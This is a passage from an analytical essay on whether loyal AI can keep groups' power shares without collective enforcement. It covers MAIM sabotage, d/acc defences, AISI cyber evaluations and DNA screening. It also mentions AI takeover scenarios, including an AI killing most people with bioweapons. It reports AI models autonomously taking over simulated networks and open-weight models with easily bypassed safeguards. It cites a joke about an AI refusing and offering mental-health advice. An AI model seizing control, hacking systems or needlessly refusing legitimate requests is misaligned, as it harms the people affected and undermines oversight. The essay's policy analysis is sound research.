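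This can protect the weak. For example, suppose three states hold 40%, 35% and 25% of all resources, and any coalition with more than half can conquer the rest. The two largest could eliminate the smallest and divide its land. But the state with 35% has a selfish reason to keep the smallest alive, because it might otherwise face a stronger rival without any allies.

Mutual deterrence can work without anyone enforcing an agreement. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook exclude outside enforcement from their model and ask when balances of power and collective security can still protect every state's sovereignty. Their analysis is a good answer to the claim that states without a ruler must always end up conquering one another.

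Mutual deterrence is a weaker substitute for a common authority when the aim is to preserve shares of influence. In a 1989 book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has *resource stability* when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. Preserving each group's share is much closer to resource stability.

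A state can survive without keeping its share of influence. In the example, the two larger states might each force the smallest to give up 10% of the total, leaving the three with 50%, 45% and 5%. The smallest state may well survive, because the state with 45% still needs it as an ally to match its rival, but it would have lost four-fifths of its share.

Resource stability doesn't guarantee share preservation either, because a war that destroys half of what every state owns leaves the distribution unchanged.

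These models also rely on an assumption that fails when destruction takes few resources. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, resources enable a state to overcome its adversaries, so a coalition can defeat an aggressor by having more resources. A coalition of 999 groups has far more resources than a laboratory with a pathogen, but this doesn't prevent the laboratory from releasing the pathogen. Groups therefore also need protection from weak actors, which balancing doesn't provide.

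Dangerous weapons might help small groups defend their shares from large ones, since nobody wants to rob a group that can destroy them. But a small group could use the same weapons to demand a larger share, as in Christiano's example of value-sensitive bargaining. If the others give in, they lose part of their shares even though deterrence has kept everyone alive.

### Mutual sabotage between AI powers

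In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers. They argue that a state which tries to dominate the world with superintelligence threatens every other state. If it succeeds, its rivals will be unable to resist it, and if it loses control of its AI, everyone may die. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.

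Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, a rival might escalate from spying on the developers to secretly damaging the AI during training, and then to openly attacking a data centre's cooling systems or power supply. If this failed, it might use missiles. Each state would expect its rivals to stop a bid for dominance, so it should see little point in making one.

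Sabotage threatens to make the project fail, which reduces $g$, as well as to hurt its owner. Unlike ordinary retaliation, it can stop even a leader who doesn't fear punishment. It also suits large AI projects, whose data centres are hard to hide and very expensive to bury. A laboratory that makes pathogens is much smaller, and rivals might never find it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, and that it can stabilise their rivalry without long treaty negotiations. MAIM is therefore a real example of deterrence without a common authority, as long as it includes only a few states.

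But the authors don't expect threats to work on everyone. They write that MAIM "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors", and their strategy includes a large nonproliferation programme. States would track advanced AI chips, stop smugglers, protect trained models from theft and make AI companies screen out malicious users. The authors think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so they want to keep terrorists from getting the means to attack.

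Each state could do some of this work at home. However, chips and stolen models can cross borders, and the paper lists coordinating nonproliferation between countries among the problems that technical fixes can't solve. A terrorist group doesn't agree to any of these controls. If states make the controls together and apply them everywhere, the controls amount to collective enforcement.

Nonproliferation also conflicts with step 2 of the sufficiency case, in which every group has AI about as capable as any rival's. Under MAIM, a few powers would keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else and sabotage one another whenever one got too far ahead. Other groups could not copy those powers' strategies.

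The balance between the powers may also be fragile. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains war as a failure of bargaining. He writes about war between people and AI systems, but much of his reasoning also applies to rival states. If two equally strong sides fight over a fixed total, and each loses 10% of it to the war, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war.

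They may still fight if they misjudge their chances. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60% from a war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein argues that such mistakes are likely with AI because its capabilities are hard to measure. Under MAIM, a state might overestimate a harmless project and attack it, or leave a dangerous one alone until sabotage could no longer stop it.

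A sudden change in power is another danger. If one side's next AI system will give it a 90% chance of winning, its rival can expect 40% from a war today and nothing from a war next year. The stronger side can promise to be generous later, but nothing would make it keep the promise. Its rival therefore has a reason to fight now. MAIM is supposed to make states hold back out of this fear, but the fear could also lead them to escalate their attacks.

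Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reduce these dangers by explaining in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack, allowing inspections of data centres and perhaps creating a joint off-switch. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades. Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI and a cap on increases in its capabilities. These are sensible ideas, but every one that depends on an agreement moves the world further from the sufficiency case, which involves no agreements.

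### The nuclear record

The best evidence for deterrence is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals with enough bombs to destroy each other, and they never fought a nuclear war. Deterrence was very probably part of the reason.

This record is encouraging, but it can't show that the danger was small. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding it entirely.

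The record also covers very few armed groups. CSBA's *Rethinking Armageddon* points out that the Cold War nuclear competition was mainly between two superpowers, although a few other states also had weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. All nine have cities, armies and governments to lose, and their rivals know where to find them. A world of 1,000 groups with hidden laboratories would be very different.

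Deterrence also operated alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and allows five states to keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether those members are diverting nuclear material to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

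The treaty alone is therefore not collective enforcement. The UN Security Council came much closer to it when it imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, even though North Korea said that it had left the treaty. The sanctions did not disarm North Korea, so even determined common enforcement can fail against a state that is willing to endure the penalties.

Agreements also shaped the relationship between the superpowers. In 1972, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that such defences could have upset the balance that discouraged both sides from striking first. The superpowers didn't need a common authority to agree on these limits, but they did have to negotiate.

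Alliances have also kept the number of nuclear states low, because countries under American protection have less need for their own bombs. That protection may now be less reassuring. Hartwich (2026) writes in *Nasty, Brutish and Short-Sighted* that American allies are reopening questions that once seemed unthinkable, and that South Korea is publicly debating its own nuclear weapons while its government officially denies it. If more countries build nuclear weapons, there may be more evidence about deterrence among many states, but the risk would be considerable.

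Political scientists disagree about whether this would be bad. Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer, because even a few bombs make a weak state too dangerous to attack. Scott Sagan replied that the routines and narrow interests of the military organisations that look after the bombs can lead to accidents, poorly protected arsenals and preventive wars.

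People have been tempted by preventive war before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, but with hundreds of new nuclear powers, the world would have to avoid such attacks many more times.

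Loyal AI could help address Sagan's worry about accidents if it guarded weapons more reliably than people do. It would help less with preventive war, since it would carry out an attack efficiently if its owner ordered one. Waltz's argument is about states, which have a lot to lose and are fairly easy to identify. It gives much less reason to arm small groups that can hide.

Some scholars who would accept a weaker nonproliferation regime recognise this problem. The Mises Institute's *If America Splits Up, What Happens to the Nukes?* cites John Mearsheimer, who argued that Ukraine would have benefited from keeping nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. It also cites Sapolsky, who expects that few countries would seek them even without the Nonproliferation Treaty. In his view, the biggest obstacle to moving beyond the treaty is the fear that terrorists would get a bomb.

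## Whether defensive technology can replace a common authority

*Defensive technology*, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, makes attacks fail or do less harm without punishing or disarming the attacker. The defender doesn't need to know who is attacking or why, so this technology could protect a group from attackers whom threats may not deter, including those who stay hidden and reckless ones such as terrorists who don't mind dying.

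If defence were good enough, it would hardly matter who owned a dangerous weapon. Attacks would fail, so groups would keep their shares of influence without anyone having to inspect laboratories.

### Buterin's programme

The best-known programme of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons, which Buterin attributes partly to its mountains, because they make the country hard to invade. He thinks technology can provide similar protection. A more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

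In *d/acc* (short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He agrees with much of Hobbes's reasoning, and where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. Unlike Hobbes, he thinks people can change how hard defence is.

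He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. A software update enables pocket air testers to detect the new virus. Most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Together with the filters, this brings the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak disappears in two months without any police force having to find the source.

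Big Think recommends the programme for societies that don't trust their institutions, and cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. People who would never accept a world police force might still buy defensive technology such as air filters.

Buterin doesn't claim that defence alone would be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. Critics told him it might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build the defences. He responded by supporting legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so that no army could get an exemption.

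He considers both measures temporary, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. But a switch that can stop nearly every large AI computer, even if its owner objects, would be collective enforcement if the three bodies made its rules jointly. So even the leading advocate of decentralized defence would keep some enforcement in reserve.

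### Protection from the second-strongest AI

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers of destruction while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

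He offers rough numbers for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so each would then infect about 0.8, and even measles would die out. The estimate depends on every part working. Without the warnings, for example, the factor is only 6, and each person with measles would still infect two or three others.

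Buterin admits that he is also more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. If attackers alone have an AI that is excellent at finding bugs, they will break into a great many systems, but if everybody has one, software developers can use it to fix bugs before release. He wants each person to be protected against manipulation by a loyal AI that runs on their own device and is only slightly less clever than the manipulator's.

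This comes close to defending the sufficiency case, and it relies on that case's second step, in which rivals have comparable AI. Buterin writes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wants capable AI to spread widely, though he doesn't support speeding up the most advanced AI just because its developers share it openly.

However, comparable AI doesn't guarantee comparable results. Suppose stopping an attack takes ten times as many resources as making one. A country with half of the world's resources can then protect itself from a group that spends its entire 1% on an attack. But if the world consists of a hundred equal groups, none has enough resources to protect itself from any other, even though all have equally good AI. The 99 potential victims would have enough together, particularly because a vaccine that one group designs can protect everyone.

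Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work. The strongest AI must not control the local authorities that provide physical security, it must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate what people read and hear so much that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since governments might all lazily rely on the same company.

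He also concedes that his biological defences don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. A biological war fought with AI would still be extremely dangerous. He hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI already in a powerful position from attacking. That may be true of an attacker with a lot to lose, but one that can't be deterred may be satisfied with killing half of humanity.

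Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He complains that people who discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep everyone safe. A powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. In the same essay, however, he supports a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware and insists that states must not exempt their armed forces from it.

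### Who has to act

Whether defence can replace a common authority depends on who has to act for the defence to work. A group can buy a *private defence* for itself, and it works whatever others do. A *shared defence* works only if most people adopt it or pay for it. A *restriction* stops other people from getting or doing something dangerous. It works by disarming potential attackers, so it isn't defensive technology in the strict sense, though people often list all three together as defences.

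| Kind of protection | Examples | What others have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private defence | Filtered air in a group's own buildings, hardened software on its own computers | Nothing |
| Shared defence | Vaccination, fixes to software that everyone uses | Adopt it or help pay for it |
| Restriction | Screening orders for DNA, withholding AI models | Go without something they may want |

Private defences are the best hope for the sufficiency case, since step 2 of the objection would be false if they stopped every serious attack. But a group's holdings include much that it can't put behind a filter. A company in a sealed building might survive a pandemic without losing any employees while its customers and suppliers died. It would still own its factories, but they would be worth very little, and it would have lost most of its share of influence.

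Shared defences affect the objection differently. If each person with a disease infects five others, an outbreak will shrink once more than 80% of people are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one person on average. If each patient infects 15 others, the figure is about 93%. A group with a tenth of the world's population can't reach either level by vaccinating only its own members, so step 2 is still true. But nobody has to restrict what anyone else owns. Step 3, which claims that someone must, therefore doesn't follow from the first two steps unless shared defences are also inadequate.

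This is a gap in the reconstructed argument, but it doesn't make the sufficiency case work. Keeping a disease away by vaccinating one another is a form of collective control, which the sufficiency case was supposed to do without. If shared defences are both necessary and adequate, the objection's conclusion still follows, but through *collective provision*, in which people jointly supply something, rather than collective enforcement. Collective provision is a much less frightening requirement because it gives nobody the power to enter other people's laboratories.

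Someone still has to pay for defensive technology. Suppose ten tenants share a building, and a better air filter costs $1,000 and is worth $300 to each of them. The filter is worth $3,000 to all ten, but no tenant gains by buying it alone. A tenant's loyal AI might well advise waiting for a neighbour to buy it. It could also help the ten write a contract in which each pays $100 as long as the others do. Such a contract is fairly easy to arrange among ten tenants but much harder among eight billion people, some of whom will refuse in the hope that others pay anyway.

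Buterin considers decentralized funding of public goods essential, because useful open-source projects often can't support themselves as businesses. In his *deep funding* scheme, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend these judgements to thousands of other projects. The scheme may divide money well, but somebody has to provide the money first. Private investment can help with defences that people will buy. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps found startups, created a programme for defensive technology after reading Buterin's essay. But investors have less reason to fund disease monitoring in a country that can't pay for it.

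A government could instead tax people to pay for shared defences. That would force some people to contribute, but it would not be collective enforcement, which concerns rules on dangerous technology. Liability for insecure equipment comes closer to collective enforcement. Buterin suggests that people should be liable if an AI hijacks their machines and uses them in a catastrophe. This would give everyone a strong reason to secure their machines, but only because a court could penalise people who had never agreed to be liable.

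### Defenders that have to obey the law

The AI researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even if people built powerful, well-behaved AGI, it would fail to stop badly behaved AGI in many situations. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust their own AI enough to let it do what defence requires.

The case that defensive technology is enough depends on AI that stays loyal to its group, so lack of trust is a problem for it. One way to keep AI loyal is to build it to ask before acting and accept correction, but an attacker's AI doesn't have to wait for approval. Byrnes considers using friendly AI that humans can't correct, and forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI. He doesn't expect either to be easy, and he doesn't think better cybersecurity or a more resilient society would be enough.

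Barten and Martin (2025) make a related argument in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. When a reader complained about the style, Barten acknowledged that AI had helped write parts of the text, but said that he and Martin had edited it heavily and vouched for its contents.

They point out that a loyal AI has an owner, and that the owner has to obey the law. The defender can't break into a stranger's computer to see whether someone is planning an attack there. An attacker's AI can spread to any server it can hack, and can pay people with stolen money. Barten and Martin consider several legal roles for a defensive AI:

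- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can do little outside them.
- The police have wider powers, but only in their own territory and only once somebody breaks a law.
- An army or secret service can act abroad, but if it does, it may start a war.
- An AI that runs a state can do whatever the constitution allows, which makes it much more important that the AI is aligned.

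Defenders have advantages too, such as legal income, public credibility and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side's advantages are larger. Getting rid of the law wouldn't make ordinary groups safe, because if every group's AI were allowed to search its neighbours' computers in self-defence, attackers would do the same and claim self-defence.

*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* goes further, arguing that an AI guarding a home can't just wait for an attack, because the attacker could first cut off the power. To be safe, the AI would have to monitor and control a much larger part of the world, possibly all of it. That conclusion seems too strong if the threat is a power cut, since the household could buy a battery. It is much more plausible for weapons that no wall or filter can stop, and private defence against those would turn into policing by whoever was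 strongest.

Barten and Martin also warn against judging defences by their average strength. Good security often consists of several imperfect layers. If each of three layers independently misses 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get through all three. But more layers of computer security don't stop a pathogen. Suppose a group can stop 99.9% of attacks on its computers, its power supply and its buildings, but only half of biological attacks. An attacker who knows this will use a pathogen and have a 50% chance of success.

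Barten and Martin call a version of this the "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, the whole defence fails. The theorem is nearly true by definition, so its importance depends on whether such a domain exists. They rate biology as currently favouring attackers strongly and computer security as favouring them moderately, though they admit these ratings are speculative.

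Seth Herd, whose scenario of many AGI owners appeared earlier, commented that defences like these might work against AGI but not against superintelligence. He expects them to provide months or years of safety. That might still be extremely valuable if people used the time to establish something more lasting.

### Evidence from computer security

Some of the best evidence about attack and defence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI. AISI used a simulated company network for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. An attacker needs 32 steps to take complete control of the network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took complete control in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude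 Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results are impressive, but the simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the AI already had access to them. It also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

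AISI also measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In its tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The length grows to about three times as much in a year at the older rate, and about six times at the newer one.

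Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI isn't sure whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much text the models could process, so its results probably understate what they can do.

Faster progress in hacking isn't necessarily bad for defenders, who can use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. In a two-week trial on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI staff used AI models to help find and fix several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This is a private defence in the strict sense, because AISI didn't need anyone else's cooperation to protect itself.

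*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI defenders, which AISI's simulated networks had lacked. The defenders strengthened the systems, watched for intruders and responded to them during the attack, and the AI attackers succeeded significantly less often. This result is good support for Buterin's point that it is misleading to improve only one side. It doesn't show that defenders would win against the most capable attackers, or that ordinary organisations could afford to run such defences all the time.

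### Withholding the most capable models

If defenders get a powerful model before attackers do, they can repair weaknesses while few people can exploit them. Some AI companies are trying this. *The Defenders Window*, a report by LRQA, a company that sells security services, discusses two such programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI has also limited GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers gets the model's full cyber capabilities.

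The advantage lasts until attackers can get a similar model without restrictions, possibly an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, change and run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

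A lead of a few months over open-weight models may be enough for some defenders and not for others. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in widely used software, and the software's maker takes a month to fix it. A bank that installs the fix within a week is protected before an open-weight model can find the flaw. A hospital that takes five months to install it is vulnerable for six months in total. If open-weight models are seven months behind, the hospital installs the fix in time, but if they are four months behind, attackers have two months to break in.

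The gap in capability can look larger than the gap in time. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a restricted model with a lead of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks about two to three times as long. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model and found that it performed significantly worse than the most recent leading models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

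Attackers don't need the best model if an older one can break into a hospital that hasn't updated its software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without resistance. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are much cheaper to run than the closed models and have safeguards that users can easily bypass. AISI warns that the narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

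Restricted access can therefore give defenders a head start of a few months, if they use the time well and nobody steals the model. Each new model gives them another chance. But if progress speeds up and the head start keeps shrinking, the slowest organisations may never catch up. Their weak security can also harm others who never chose it, such as a hospital's patients and partners.

Withholding a model is a restriction, but it isn't quite private policing. Like a locksmith who sells lockpicks only to other locksmiths, OpenAI decides who may use its own product. It can't stop someone else from making a similar one, as a police force could.

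The comparison is less reassuring when only two or three companies make working lockpicks. These companies choose which defenders get early access, and therefore whose systems become safe first. A small country or a competitor might have to wait until attackers have similar tools. Like nonproliferation under MAIM, this selective access conflicts with step 2 of the sufficiency case. The companies' rules aren't collective enforcement either, because the companies make them alone.

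A common rule against releasing such models openly, by contrast, would require collective enforcement, even if private companies did all the day-to-day work of checking customers. The rule would have to bind developers who preferred to release their models, wherever they were, because it would fail as soon as one of them released one.

### Biology and the screening of DNA orders

Defence against pathogens depends partly on how many people can make them. AI could increase that number sharply if it let beginners do an expert's work. Hong and colleagues tested a related question in a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

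This is reassuring evidence against the claim that a chatbot could already turn almost anyone into a capable biologist. But the percentages amount to about four people in the AI group and five in the other, so one more success with AI would have made the groups equal. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Because the participants were novices, the trial didn't measure how much AI would help a trained scientist, who already has most of the practical skill they lacked.

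Attackers need materials whether or not AI helps them. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a dangerous organism. Barten and Martin include this screening among their biological defences and note that it needs no AI. The screening is a restriction because it works by refusing sales.

Screening also has to cover nearly every seller, because if nine companies out of ten check their orders, a determined attacker will look for the tenth. A company that pays for careful screening may lose business to one that doesn't, so each company has a reason to want a common rule.

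Governments have moved towards such rules unevenly. In 2024, the United States adopted a framework that required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. It didn't bind private buyers without that funding. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

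A company that screens orders voluntarily, or because its customers would otherwise lose their grants, isn't taking part in collective enforcement. A law requiring every seller in a country to screen would come much closer, but buyers could still order from abroad. Only a rule that bound unwilling sellers in every country would fully meet the definition. Air filters and vaccines could make a missed order less dangerous, and the better they become, the less complete that rule would need to be.

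## Whether aligned AI could produce the enforcement it needs

Some weapons can ruin a group whatever it does with its own holdings. Step 6 of the objection concludes that the sufficiency case then depends on the collective control its defenders hoped to do without. An argument can presuppose something without being circular, but a critic could make the further charge that this case is circular because it presupposes the enforcement it was meant to make unnecessary. The objection is more serious if that charge is correct.

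### What it means to presuppose enforcement

The sufficiency case concludes that humans stay in control. It would be partly circular if one of its premises were that humans will jointly police dangerous technology, because that premise assumes part of the conclusion.

None of the argument's steps includes this premise. Step 4, that the parties compete over a fixed total, comes closest. When destruction is easy, the total stays fixed only if something prevents the destruction, such as collective enforcement. But a defender might believe the total is fixed for other reasons, such as great confidence in vaccines or a belief that nobody will want to destroy anything. Those reasons may be bad, but they don't make the argument circular. The charge of circularity applies only to a defender who believes the total is fixed because people will police the weapons together.

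More often, an argument relies on something its author never mentions because it has always been there. Suppose a homeowner says a good lock is enough to stop burglars, forgetting that the lock takes ten minutes to drill through and works only because the police usually arrive in five. His advice would fail in a town without police. The sufficiency case may rely on enforcement as a *background condition* in the same way. States already ban private nuclear weapons and restrict access to some pathogens, so loyal AI might only have to deal with the dangers that remain. On this reading, the case is incomplete but not circular.

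A defender can reply that the case allows for existing states, since its claim is only that humans need no *further* collective control. This is a fair reading, but it requires today's enforcement to remain adequate once every group has powerful AI. In the earlier example, police who stopped 99% of 1,000 dangerous groups gave the world a 99% chance of surviving the year. If AI raises the number of groups to 10,000 and the police still stop 99%, 100 groups escape them and the chance falls to 90%. To restore it to 99%, the police would have to stop 99.9% of the groups, and that improvement would be further collective control.

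Enforcement could also be a product of loyal AI, if the AI helps people set it up. This isn't circular, since someone who hires a good lawyer may end up with a good contract without having one beforehand. This is the most promising reading for a defender, but it changes the claim in the sufficiency case. According to step 5, groups can keep their shares without any agreement with the others. On this reading they would still need an agreement, even if AI helped them reach it.

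### An assumption or a goal

Christiano's account allows that people could produce enforcement, since they can do more than copy a rival. He writes that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", and that where the strategy-stealing assumption fails, people may need a technical solution or coordination. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to him, because he doesn't rule out that people will have to act together.

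The 99 human groups in Taylor's proof never have to talk to one another, but stopping a minority may require them to. To stop an AI from releasing a pathogen, for example, they would have to notice the plan, agree that it was dangerous and decide who should go to the laboratory. If each group waited for another to go, none would stop the AI, even though together they owned 99% of the world.

Wei Dai, who thought of strategy-stealing as a goal, argued that it was worth pursuing only if matching other groups' strategies would get people most of what they really wanted, and if a world in which they could do so was fairly easy to bring about. If either condition was false, he wrote, people would do better to try something else, such as getting far enough ahead to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI from arising, or getting the world's governments to prevent it together.

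Both of Dai's alternatives are forms of enforcement, though only the one that involves governments comes close to being collective.

A defender who assumes that groups can match each other's strategies has to explain why they still could when destruction is easy. The defender can avoid the charge of circularity by treating this ability as a goal instead, with enforcement as one of the things people have to build to reach it. But the goal may be impossible to reach, so the defender then has to show that loyal AI would help people reach it.

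### What a loyal adviser could do

An individually aligned AI has no obligation to outsiders, but it could still help protect them if its owner would benefit. Dai worried that an unaligned AI might follow a plan that people and their AI could not observe or understand, and so could not copy. Christiano answered that an aligned AI wouldn't have to watch its rival, because it could find the plan by the same procedure. An AI that searches widely for ways to protect its owner's factories might well find that a worldwide ban on a pathogen is cheaper than sealing every building, and it would then recommend the ban solely for its owner's sake.

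In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter made an argument that relied on advice of this kind. People with wise and loyal AI would ask it what would happen under various ways of running a government or a company, and would choose something else if it predicted that people would lose all power. The commenter expected selfishness to be enough, even without coordination, because shareholders and officials don't want to lose their power, but added that problems which require coordination might be different.

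Destruction that takes few resources is a problem of that kind. The commenter also treated the spread of biological weapons as a separate danger, and thought it fairly plausible that conflicts would kill more than half of humanity during a period of very rapid AI progress, but offered the reassurance that some humans would still be in charge afterwards. That is a reasonable answer to a paper about humans losing control to machines, but it does much less for a group that wants to keep its share of the original total.

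A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author questioned who would ask aligned AI for help. The co-author argued that prime ministers and chief executives already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them, often without noticing, and imagined an AI telling its user that people are gradually losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then refuses to explain how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers some mental health advice instead.

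A perfectly loyal AI wouldn't refuse, so this joke doesn't refute the sufficiency case as stated. But it describes a real problem for anyone who also wants AI to obey the law, as Forethought recommends to prevent coups. An AI that would never help overthrow a good government might also be of little use against a bad one. Helping to arrange a treaty is usually legal, so this is less of a problem for enforcement than for revolution.

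Another participant on the authors' side doubted that people would have time to take advice. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that spends days on a real one will fall behind. The participant imagined two teams of people and AI, where only the more powerful team survives the week. The people in Team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in Team B give the same instruction, but add that they must remain in charge. The participant expected Team A to win, with its people no longer in power.

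The commenter who had defended advisers replied that the people in Team B could tell their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible. The AI could then compete as hard as Team A's and leave its owners to decide how to use what it gained. It would also have to keep them alive, but that would cost little once AI had made the economy much larger. This seems a good answer if both teams' AI is perfectly loyal. The dispute also has little to do with how easy destruction is, because both teams would be competing as hard as they could, and neither would have a reason to stop the other from acquiring a pathogen until its own survival was at stake.

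Advice also depends on what the owner wants. Christiano worries that some people won't understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI will give them new ways to ruin it. One of the paper's authors thinks that some leaders might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and letting their AI do as it pleases afterwards. A loyal adviser to such a leader would have little reason to recommend making sacrifices for a ban that mainly protects people in later centuries.

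### A contract to pay for policing

An aligned AI may advise its owner to do nothing, even if the owner understands the danger and cares about it. Suppose there are 100 groups that each own 100 units of wealth, and each expects to lose 10 units to attacks. A police force that prevented all the losses would cost 200 units, or 2 per group. Each group would then keep 98 units instead of 90, so policing is worth paying for.

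Suppose that each group decides alone, and that the amount of protection is proportional to the money collected. A group that pays 2 units funds a hundredth of the policing, which saves every group 0.1 units. The payment is worth 10 units to the world but only 0.1 to the group that makes it. A loyal AI that calculates correctly will tell its owner to keep the money, and all 100 groups will get the same advice. Wiser advisers wouldn't change this, because the advice already serves each group's own interests.

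Like the tenants who needed an air filter, the groups could solve the problem with a contract that binds them only if all 100 sign. A group that refuses gets no policing, while a group that signs gains 8 units if the others sign too and loses nothing if they don't. Each AI can therefore recommend signing purely out of its own group's self-interest. This is the best case for treating enforcement as a product of loyal AI, because the groups end up paying for a police force even though they start with no common authority and don't care about one another.

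AI could make such contracts much easier to arrange. Carlsmith mentions a common hope that better technology will help people make commitments that others can trust. Loyal AI could also negotiate with 99 other parties at once, or work out which groups a draft would treat badly. A hundred groups might then reach a deal that human diplomats would have abandoned.

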